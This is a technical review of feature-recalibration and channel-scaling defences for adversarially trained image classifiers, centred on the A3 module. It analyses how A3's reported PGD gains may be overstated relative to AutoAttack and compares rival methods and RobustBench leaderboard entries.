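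FTA2C (Gao, Liu and colleagues, *Neural Networks*, 2026) combines recalibration with feature alignment. Gonçalves and colleagues describe it as a refinement of FSR that also uses a Gumbel-softmax mask and brings the features of clean and attacked images closer together. FSR's recalibration loss requires only that the corrected features predict the right class, which many different feature maps could do. The clean version of the same image gives a more specific target, which was also the argument for adversarial logit pairing. However, AR-AT showed that a symmetric matching loss can pull the clean features towards the attacked ones.

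FTA2C adds 8.5 times as many parameters as FSR. Its 10.71 million extra parameters nearly double the size of a ResNet-18 and increase computation by 31%. The larger module had no consistent advantage when Gonçalves and colleagues retrained both on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, FTA2C scored below FSR with standard adversarial training and above it with TRADES.

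## Activation Amplification and Attenuation (A3): learning from deliberately worsened features

Gonçalves and colleagues, who had criticised recalibration blocks as mostly extra parameters, proposed a much smaller module in June 2026. Activation Amplification and Attenuation (A3) learns a mask over channels and uses a fixed formula to set how strongly to scale them. During training, it also reverses the scaling to produce worse features as examples of what to avoid. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and standard adversarial training, A3 raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 49.12% to 58.66%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 44.28% to 47.28%.

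### How the scaling works

The idea comes from out-of-distribution detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike the training data. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, reported that pruning small activations (setting them to zero) harms detection, while scaling activations up helps. Gonçalves and colleagues treat adversarial examples as another kind of unfamiliar input. However, *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that pruning worked better over a broad range of settings on three of four benchmarks, so the case for scaling over pruning is less settled than Gonçalves and colleagues suggest.

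The detection methods compute their scaling factor by selecting the largest activations. This hard selection could mask gradients, as k-winners-take-all did. The methods also use an exponential, which can produce very large factors. A3 replaces the selection with a learned mask and the exponential with logarithms.

The module usually follows the network's last block. It pools each channel to its mean, multiplies the resulting list by a learned square matrix, and turns each result into a mask value m between 0 and 1 with the Gumbel-softmax that FSR uses. If b is the sum of the absolute activations in a channel, the module then computes

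$$s_1=\sum_k b_k,\qquad s_2=\sum_k m_k b_k,\qquad f=\frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

The factor f grows with the masked channels' share of the total activation. Masked channels get the scaling factor f and the others get 1 − f:

$$r_k=f\,m_k+(1-f)(1-m_k)$$

Changing one sign switches between the two modes:

$$z^{\text{att}}_k=(1-r_k)\,z_k,\qquad z^{\text{amp}}_k=(1+r_k)\,z_k$$

The network makes its predictions from the attenuated features and uses the amplified ones only in training.

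Suppose the mask selects the two harmful channels, 3 and 4, of the attacked image in the four-channel example. The activations add up to 6 and the masked ones to 3, so f = ln 4 / ln 7 = 0.71.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked activation | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.50 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Attenuated | 1.42 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
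| Amplified | 2.58 | 1.29 | 2.57 | 2.57 | −1.92 |

Attenuation corrects the prediction, and amplification makes the error worse. Attenuation also shrinks the helpful channels, so the logits become smaller overall.

The logarithms make the module suppress masked channels even when those channels hold a small share of the total activation. If the activations added up to 1,000 and the masked channels held half of that, f would be 0.90, so A3 would multiply the masked channels by 0.10 and the others by 0.90. With the same total, A3 would shrink the masked channels more than the others if they held over 3% of it. With the plain ratio of s₂ to s₁, they would need to hold over 50%.

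The mask separates useful channels from less useful ones, even though no loss term directly specifies which channels are harmful. When Gonçalves and colleagues kept only the masked channels of a trained network, clean accuracy was 32.40%, compared with 85.04% when they kept only the unmasked channels.

### The ranking and contrastive losses

The ranking loss compares the attenuated features of the attacked image with the amplified features of the clean one:

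$$L_{\text{rank}}=\max\big(\mathrm{CE}(p_{\text{att}}(x'),y)-\mathrm{CE}(p_{\text{amp}}(x),y),\;0\big)$$

This loss term is zero once the attenuated features give a lower cross-entropy than the amplified features. Until then, training can reduce it by improving the predictions from the attenuated features or worsening those from the amplified features.

The contrastive loss works on the logits l and measures their similarity with the cosine:

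$$L_{\text{cl}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(l_{\text{att}}(x'),\,l_{\text{att}}(x))/\tau}}{e^{\cos(l_{\text{att}}(x'),\,l_{\text{att}}(x))/\tau}+e^{\cos(l_{\text{att}}(x'),\,l_{\text{amp}}(x))/\tau}}$$

This loss pulls the attacked image's logits towards those of the clean image and away from the amplified ones, so A3 combines channel suppression with a form of adversarial logit pairing. As in AR-AT, shrinking the logits doesn't lower the loss because it uses the cosine, but A3 has no stop-gradient to protect the clean logits.

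The full objective adds both terms to the loss of standard adversarial training, TRADES or MART:

$$L=L_{\text{main}}+L_{\text{rank}}+5\,L_{\text{cl}}$$

With τ set to 10, the contrastive term has a weaker effect than its weight of 5 suggests. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the exponents lie between −0.1 and 0.1, where the weighted loss is nearly linear. The term therefore amounts to adding about a quarter of the difference between the two cosines to the total loss.

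The amplified features are only slightly worse than the attenuated ones. The trained network has 84.16% clean accuracy in amplification mode and 84.37% in attenuation mode. Amplification mainly makes the network more confident, with an average confidence of 94.7% in its correct predictions on clean images. In attenuation mode under PGD-100, the average is 60.9%. A confidence of 95% in the correct class gives a cross-entropy of about 0.05, and 61% gives about 0.50, so a typical image doesn't satisfy the ranking loss. If training images behave similarly, the ranking loss keeps pushing down the confidence of the amplified predictions. Both modes use the same underlying features, so the attenuated predictions probably become less confident too.

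### Results with the module on and off

Gonçalves and colleagues trained A3 on two networks with three kinds of adversarial training. Averaged over those six combinations, the gains in percentage points were:

| Dataset | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2.0 | 1.8 |

A3 raised accuracy under AutoAttack in all 18 settings, by 0.9 to 4.3 points. The gain measured with PGD is much too high on CIFAR-10 but only slightly too high on Tiny ImageNet.

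They also switched the module off in a trained ResNet-18, leaving an ordinary network with weights learned alongside A3. These are the CIFAR-10 results with standard adversarial training:

| Attack | Loss the attack follows | Trained without A3 | Trained with A3, module off | Trained with A3, module on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.04% | 85.11% | 84.37% |
| FGSM | cross-entropy | 56.96% | 57.78% | 62.43% |
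| PGD-20 | cross-entropy | 49.12% | 51.56% | 58.66% |
| PGD-100 | cross-entropy | 47.51% | 48.87% | 57.01% |
| C&W | logit margin | 48.19% | 51.62% | 52.33% |
| AutoAttack | several | 44.28% | 46.72% | 47.28% |

Under AutoAttack, 2.4 of the 3.0 points remain with the module off, so they come from training. Under PGD-20, 7.1 of the 9.5 points disappear when the module is off. Under C&W, as under AutoAttack, only a small share depends on the module (0.7 of 4.1 points).

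The 2.4-point gain is the most trustworthy part of the result because, with the module off, there is no mask or scaling for an adaptive attack to exploit, so AutoAttack is a fair test. Some of the gain could come from reduced overfitting, because Gonçalves and colleagues don't say whether they tested the best or the last checkpoint. Wang, Ye and colleagues, who proposed Robust Alignment, got 46.74% from standard adversarial training at its best checkpoint, though with different training settings.

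### Why PGD probably overstates the gain

Suppressing harmful channels does not seem to explain the PGD result, because removing them altogether made little difference. Setting the masked channels to zero gave 51.02% accuracy under PGD-20, about the same as leaving all channels unscaled. A3's scaling, which lies between these two extremes, gave 58.66%.

A likelier explanation is that smaller logits weaken attacks that follow cross-entropy. Croce and Hein give the gradient of this loss, which for logits z and probabilities p can be written as

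$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x\,(z_i-z_y)$$

The attack lowers the true class's logit and raises each wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose the true class has a logit of 4, its closest rival 3, and eight other classes 0. The rival then has 72% of the weight on wrong classes. Halving all the logits leaves the prediction unchanged but lowers the rival's share to 36%, so most of the weight falls on eight classes that are unlikely to overtake the true class. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so this mix of classes still affects it, though the gradient's overall size does not. C&W is unaffected because it uses only the logits of the true class and its strongest rival.

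The table fits this account. PGD-100 lowers accuracy by 2.8 points more than C&W when the module is off, but C&W lowers it by 4.7 points more than PGD-100 when the module is on. The account may also explain why the exaggeration is small on Tiny ImageNet, where C&W was already the stronger attack on the networks without A3.

Cross-entropy can also be a poor target for an attack even when the attack maximises it perfectly. Among ten classes, a network that gives the true class 12% and every other class just under 10% is right with a loss of 2.1, while one that gives the true class 45% and another class 46% is wrong with a loss of only 0.8. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, meaning that a higher value doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, and recommend replacing it.

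Extreme confidence levels can also distort the results of attacks on text classifiers. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) rescaled the logits of a two-class network until its confidence was barely above 50%. Its predictions on clean text didn't change, but its accuracy under a character-level attack rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. They advise attackers to rescale the logits to undo this effect. A3's confidence is far less extreme, but the same test would be informative and take little compute.

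Gonçalves and colleagues present the lower confidence as an advantage, because the network is less sure of its mistakes under attack. They also report that attenuation lowers the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.0715 to 0.0685 on clean images. The 0.0685 figure doesn't fit their other results. The attenuated network's average confidence on clean images works out at about 66% and its accuracy is 84%, so its calibration error should be at least 0.18.

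### The gradient checks

The supplement reports three checks for gradient masking, based on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A3's accuracy fell as PGD took more steps, up to 200, and as the budget grew from 2/255 to 64/255. Within AutoAttack, the black-box Square Attack was weaker than each of the three white-box attacks. Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that A3 doesn't rely on masked gradients.

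These checks make severe masking unlikely, at least the kind seen in the unstable TRADES networks that Li and colleagues studied, where Square Attack did far more damage than PGD. But we can't tell from them whether using cross-entropy weakens the attack. The step and budget tests both run PGD on that loss, so A3's steady lead over the plain network in those tests could come from a weakened attack. The black-box comparison can also miss this problem, as it did when Croce and Hein tested Kim and Wang's network.

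Two further measurements would help to identify the cause. Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition, which estimates how much further the loss could rise from the point x̂ where the attack stopped:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big\langle x+\delta-\hat{x},\;\nabla_x L(\hat{x})\big\rangle$$

A large value means the attack got stuck, while a small value, together with PGD's weak results on A3, would mean it had maximised the wrong loss. Margin Decomposition, the staged attack that Bai and colleagues ran on CAS, would show whether one logit's gradient dominates the other's. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and Bailey, 2020) found this problem in six of 17 defences.

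The paper doesn't include an attack designed for A3. An attacker could target the logit margin of each wrong class in turn, rescale the logits, or use a smoother mask when computing gradients. An attacker could also craft images with the module switched off and test them with it on. The paper doesn't specify how A3 treats the mask's random noise at test time. If the noise remains, the attack should average its gradients over many passes. Such attacks might remove the last 0.6 points under AutoAttack (56 of the 10,000 test images).

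### What the losses and scaling formula contribute

Gonçalves and colleagues retrained the ResNet-18 with one part of A3 changed at a time:

| Version | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Full A3 | 58.66% | 47.28% |
| No contrastive loss | 58.02% | 46.70% |
| No ranking loss | 51.41% | 45.41% |
| Ranking loss allowed to go below zero | 52.05% | 46.84% |
| Ranking loss replaced by cross-entropy on attacked images | 53.50% | 46.73% |
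| Plain ratio instead of logarithms | 51.95% | 46.85% |
| Hard mask | 52.23% | 46.83% |
| Module after the first block | 52.12% | 47.02% |

Replacing the ranking loss, the logarithms or the soft mask with a simpler version lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by only about half a point, although each seems essential when judged by PGD. The fifth row is the most informative because its substitute for the ranking loss doesn't use amplified features. Comparing against worsened predictions therefore adds about 0.6 points over giving the attacked images more weight. The contrastive loss, which still uses amplified features in that row, adds a similar amount.

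The worsened predictions can't replace ordinary training. When Gonçalves and colleagues kept only the part of the ranking loss that rewards errors in amplification mode, clean accuracy fell to 11.19%, little better than guessing. That reward has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering the total loss by making the amplified predictions worse.

The soft mask mattered more on the larger WideResNet-34-10, where it beat the hard mask by 1.8 points under AutoAttack. Placing modules after each of the last two blocks of the ResNet-18 lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 36.87%, well below that of the network without A3.

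### Cost

Almost all of A3's parameters are in the square matrix that produces the mask. With 512 channels, this matrix has about 262,000 weights and adds 2.4% to the ResNet-18's parameters, whereas FSR adds 11%. A3 increases the computation per image by 0.4%. On the WideResNet, it adds 0.9% to the parameters and 0.1% to the computation.

These figures understate the compute needed for training. Both new losses need the clean image's logits as well as the attacked image's, so each update requires an extra pass through the network when A3 is combined with standard adversarial training. TRADES and MART already process both images, so combining A3 with them avoids most of this extra computation.

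## How the modules compare under one test, and how large the gains are

To compare A3 with earlier work, Gonçalves and colleagues retrained seven other methods and put them all through the same attacks. These are their results for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, in order of AutoAttack accuracy:

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | Worst of four | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
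| CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% | 46.97% | 43.40% |
| CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% | 47.55% | 43.65% |
| None | 85.04% | 49.12% | 46.05% | 44.28% |
| FTA2C | 82.35% | 52.03% | 47.14% | 45.42% |
| EMFF | 81.82% | 51.04% | 47.25% | 45.84% |
| FSR | 82.78% | 51.45% | 47.67% | 45.92% |
| FPCM | 85.51% | 49.92% | 47.25% | 46.14% |
| RiFT | 85.57% | 50.79% | 47.59% | 46.21% |
| A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 51.04% | 47.28% |

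"Worst of four" again refers to FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and C&W. Every method beats the plain network by that measure, but CAS and CIFS fall below it under AutoAttack. The plain network's accuracy is 1.8 points lower under AutoAttack than in the worst-of-four result, and most of the other methods lose about the same or less. CAS, CIFS and A3 each lose between 3.6 and 3.9 points, so testing with only the ordinary gradient attacks overstates their robustness the most.

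### FPCM, RiFT and EMFF

Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, proposed the Frequency Preference Control Module (FPCM), which turns down fine detail in a network's feature maps. A filter extracts the coarse, low-frequency part of each channel, and the module gives this part more weight than the rest:

$$\tilde f=\alpha\, f_{\text{low}}+(1-\alpha)\,(f-f_{\text{low}}),\qquad 0.5\le\alpha\le 1$$

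The network learns a value of α for each channel. In a trained WideResNet-34-10, the average was 0.69 after the first stage of layers and 0.77 after the third, and the values hardly changed from one image to another. FPCM therefore behaves almost like a fixed filter. Unlike CAS, it does not predict which class an attacker could target.

*Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents RiFT, which fine-tunes the layer of an adversarially trained network that matters least to its robustness, and adds nothing to the network. To find that layer, RiFT searches each layer for the small change in weights that most increases the loss on attacked images. In a ResNet-18, this change lowered robust accuracy by 53 points in one layer and by 3 in another. RiFT fine-tunes the least sensitive layer on clean images, then blends the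 old and new weights, choosing the blend with the best clean accuracy among those that keep robust accuracy within 0.1 points of its starting value.

According to Gonçalves and colleagues, EMFF (2025) estimates how uncertain the features are at several layers and uses these estimates to refine the features. It draws on evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs an amount of evidence for each class and a low total indicates uncertainty.

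### Results across 18 settings

Gonçalves and colleagues repeated the comparison on three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet), with two networks and three kinds of adversarial training. Averaging their results gives these changes from the plain network, in percentage points:

| Method | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Settings with a gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | −0.06 | −1.25 | 0 of 18 |
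| CIFS | +0.24 | −1.11 | 0 of 18 |
| FTA2C | +0.52 | +0.13 | 11 of 18 |
| FSR | +0.23 | +0.21 | 14 of 18 |
| FPCM | +0.38 | +0.50 | 12 of 18 |
| RiFT | +0.75 | +0.64 | 14 of 16 |
| EMFF | +1.53 | +1.32 | 17 of 18 |
| A3 | +4.23 | +2.28 | 18 of 18 |

The RiFT figures leave out the WideResNet-34-10 trained with MART on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because the published RiFT results for those two settings are identical in every column to its results with TRADES or standard training. This looks like a copying error.

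CAS and CIFS lost 0.5 to 2.1 points of accuracy under AutoAttack in every setting. Under PGD-20, CAS beat the plain network in 10 settings and CIFS in 13, usually by less than half a point. Testing only with PGD would have made both modules look harmless or slightly helpful.

The first table also poorly predicts how the other methods perform elsewhere. EMFF ranks in the middle of it but has the second-best average, and it beats A3 on Tiny ImageNet when the WideResNet is trained with TRADES or MART. FSR and FTA2C gain more than a point in the first table but almost nothing on average. Both lower the WideResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.4 to 1.8 points under standard training and MART.

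### Why CIFS did better in its original test

Yan and colleagues reported AutoAttack accuracies of 44.00% for a plain ResNet-18, 42.70% with CAS and 46.20% with CIFS. Both teams found that CAS lowers robustness, and their plain networks scored almost the same. Their results differ on CIFS, which raised accuracy by 2.2 points in the original test and lowered it by 0.6 in the later one.

The choice of attacks is one likely reason, because Yan and colleagues ran only two of the four attacks in AutoAttack. In the 2026 comparison, CIFS was 1.5 points ahead of the plain network on the worst-of-four measure and fell behind only under the full AutoAttack. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023. The two attacks missing from Yan and colleagues' test may therefore be the ones that hurt CIFS.

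Differences in training may also have played a part. The original CIFS network had 83.86% clean accuracy and the retrained one 80.62%, even though the plain network's clean accuracy was slightly higher in the later comparison. The newer training settings may suit CIFS less well. Yan and colleagues used weaker weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and tested the network at the end of training, when CIFS has the most overfitting to correct.

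Chance is a less convincing explanation for CIFS's gain. With 2,000 test images, each accuracy has a margin of error of about two points, but CIFS also gained 2.6 points on a WideResNet and 1.5 points on SVHN (42.10%, against 40.60% for the plain network).

### How far to trust the ranking

Gonçalves and colleagues tested their own method against its rivals. They used the official code and recommended settings for each rival, but they chose A3's settings by measuring its accuracy on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, the same combination as in the first table. FPCM allows a check on how its rivals fared, because Bu and colleagues had published AutoAttack results for the same networks, averaged over five runs:

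| CIFAR-10 network and training | Bu and colleagues, plain | With FPCM | Gonçalves and colleagues, plain | With FPCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 47.42% | 49.26% | 44.28% | 46.14% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.55% | 49.93% | 46.98% | 48.67% |
| WideResNet-34-10, standard | 51.43% | 51.87% | 48.18% | 47.36% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 52.30% | 52.88% | 49.33% | 48.54% |

In the first row, the two teams found almost the same gain. On the larger network, a small gain became a small loss.

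Bu and colleagues' plain ResNet-18 reached 47.42%, slightly more than the 47.28% that A3 reached in the 2026 comparison. They used a lower learning rate, stronger weight decay and 20 more epochs. Bai and colleagues' plain ResNet-18 scored only 41.90% at its last checkpoint, so published results for standard adversarial training on this network span at least 5.5 points. No method in the 2026 comparison gains that much under AutoAttack in any setting.

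RiFT's result also suggests that the plain baseline was weak. In Zhu and colleagues' own tests, RiFT raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 81.46% to 83.44%, but its accuracy under PGD-10 by only 0.02 points. Adding RiFT to four other training methods changed robust accuracy by at most 0.05 points. The blending rule should produce small changes like these, since it selects for clean accuracy and only prevents robustness from falling. Yet in the 2026 comparison, RiFT gained 1.7 points under PGD-20 and 1.9 under AutoAttack on the same architecture.

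The choice of checkpoint could explain this. Zhu and colleagues apply RiFT to the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. If the 2026 comparison did the same for RiFT but tested the plain network at the end of training, most of RiFT's gain would come from avoiding robust overfitting. A3's lead over the plain network at its most robust checkpoint might then be closer to one point than three. Gonçalves and colleagues don't say which checkpoints they used, so this is a guess.

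They don't mention repeated runs either. Zhu and colleagues found standard deviations below 0.2 points across three random seeds, though under PGD-10. EMFF, FSR, FPCM and RiFT are within 0.4 points of one another in the first table, so another run could easily change their order. A3's lead over the plain network is too large to be explained by that kind of variation.

Standard AutoAttack also does not target any extra classifier inside a defence. Attacking those classifiers could only lower the scores of CAS and CIFS further, so the conclusion that they perform poorly still holds. The gains of the methods that beat the plain network are less certain, because this comparison did not test any of them with an attack designed for it.

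### What larger networks and more data add

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench puts these gains in proportion. The strongest entries train on synthetic images made by generative models, which supply far more examples than the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. These are some of the entries as of April 2026:

| Network | Synthetic training images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
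| ResNet-18 | none | 85.71% | 52.48% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 1 million | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million | 87.35% | 58.63% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million | 87.50% | 63.44% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.25% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million, from better diffusion models | 93.25% | 70.69% |
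| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

On the WideResNet-70-16, using a million synthetic images comes with a gain of 7 points, and using the best synthetic data comes with a gain of 13.5. Most of these entries come from different papers that also changed other parts of training, so the data may not account for all of the difference. The effect of network size is easier to isolate because the three entries with 100 million images all come from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). Moving from the PreActResNet-18 to the WideResNet-28-10 added 4.8 points, and moving from there to the WideResNet-70-16 added another 2.7.

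Clean accuracy rises along with robustness in the strongest entries, but most of the modules lower clean accuracy. The top entry has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, close to the 94.78% that the leaderboard lists for an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10.

Better training recipes also help without extra images. A3's best CIFAR-10 result on a ResNet-18 is 49.27%, obtained with TRADES, while the ResNet-18 in the table scores 52.48%. On a WideResNet-34-10, A3's best result is 51.62%, compared with 58.04% for the best leaderboard entry that uses that network without extra data.

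A gain of one to three points can still be useful. A3 adds 0.4% to a ResNet-18's computation per image, while training a very large network on hundreds of millions of images is beyond most research groups. If a module still improved a strong network, the gain would take little extra computation. The leaderboard offers some evidence on whether modules do so.

### Add-ons among the leading entries

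None of the eight methods in the 2026 comparison appears on the leaderboard. The most similar method near the top is *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations within the channels of a trained network. For each channel, it records the mean and standard deviation of the activations over the training set, then replaces any activation close to the mean with the mean itself, so an attacker gains nothing from small changes around that value. It doesn't estimate how much a channel matters to a class.

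Another leading entry adds a neural ODE block, a layer that moves features towards stable points by following a differential equation. RobustBench lists each of these networks under AutoAttack and under the strongest attack known to work on it:

| Add-on and base network | Base, AutoAttack | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MeanSparse*, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
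| *MeanSparse*, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three add-ons raised the AutoAttack score by at least a point, but all three networks scored below their base networks when the attack was adapted to the add-on. For *MeanSparse*, the stronger attack computed gradients through a smooth substitute for the new operation, and an attacker could do the same with CAS. For the neural ODE block, the attacker crafted images on the base network and tested them on the modified one.

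The same tests could be run on the modules in the 2026 comparison. Gonçalves and colleagues report a 3.0-point AutoAttack gain for A3 on the ResNet-18, which is within the range of gains that the stronger attacks erased here. But 2.4 of those points remained with the module switched off, so an attack on the module can't remove them.

One strong entry in the table, the RaWideResNet-70-16 from *Robust Principles* (2023), does scale channels. It uses squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which are general-purpose layers that learn a multiplier for each channel from the pooled activations, without predicting a class. With 50 million synthetic images, the network scored 71.07%, compared with 70.69% for the WideResNet-70-16 trained on the same number. The design also changed the network's proportions and activation functions, so the contribution of channel scaling is unclear.

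*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024), also near the top, matches clean and attacked images in the network's output rather than in their features. It revises the kind of KL penalty that TRADES uses. Its WideResNet-28-10, trained with 20 million synthetic images, scored 67.73%, 0.4 points more than an earlier entry with the same network and number of images.

FPCM has come closest to being tested on a strong baseline. Bu and colleagues combined it with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains a network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights as well as its inputs. FPCM still improved this better baseline, raising AutoAttack accuracy from 50.21% to 51.28% on a ResNet-18 and from 53.90% to 55.18% on a WideResNet-34-10. They also trained a WideResNet-70-16 with FPCM and AWP and no extra data. It reached 57.62%, almost the same as the 57.61% of LAS-AWP, a method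 that learns how to generate its training attacks. They didn't report results for that network with AWP alone, so FPCM's contribution at that size is unknown.

None of the published tests of these eight methods seems to use a network trained on millions of synthetic images, where the gains might be smaller. Some of the gain from modules such as CIFS comes from reducing the overfitting that early stopping also reduces, and Rice and colleagues found that additional training images raised robust accuracy well beyond what early stopping achieved. Adding A3 or EMFF to one of the smaller leaderboard networks, and training it with the same synthetic images, would show how much of the gain remains.
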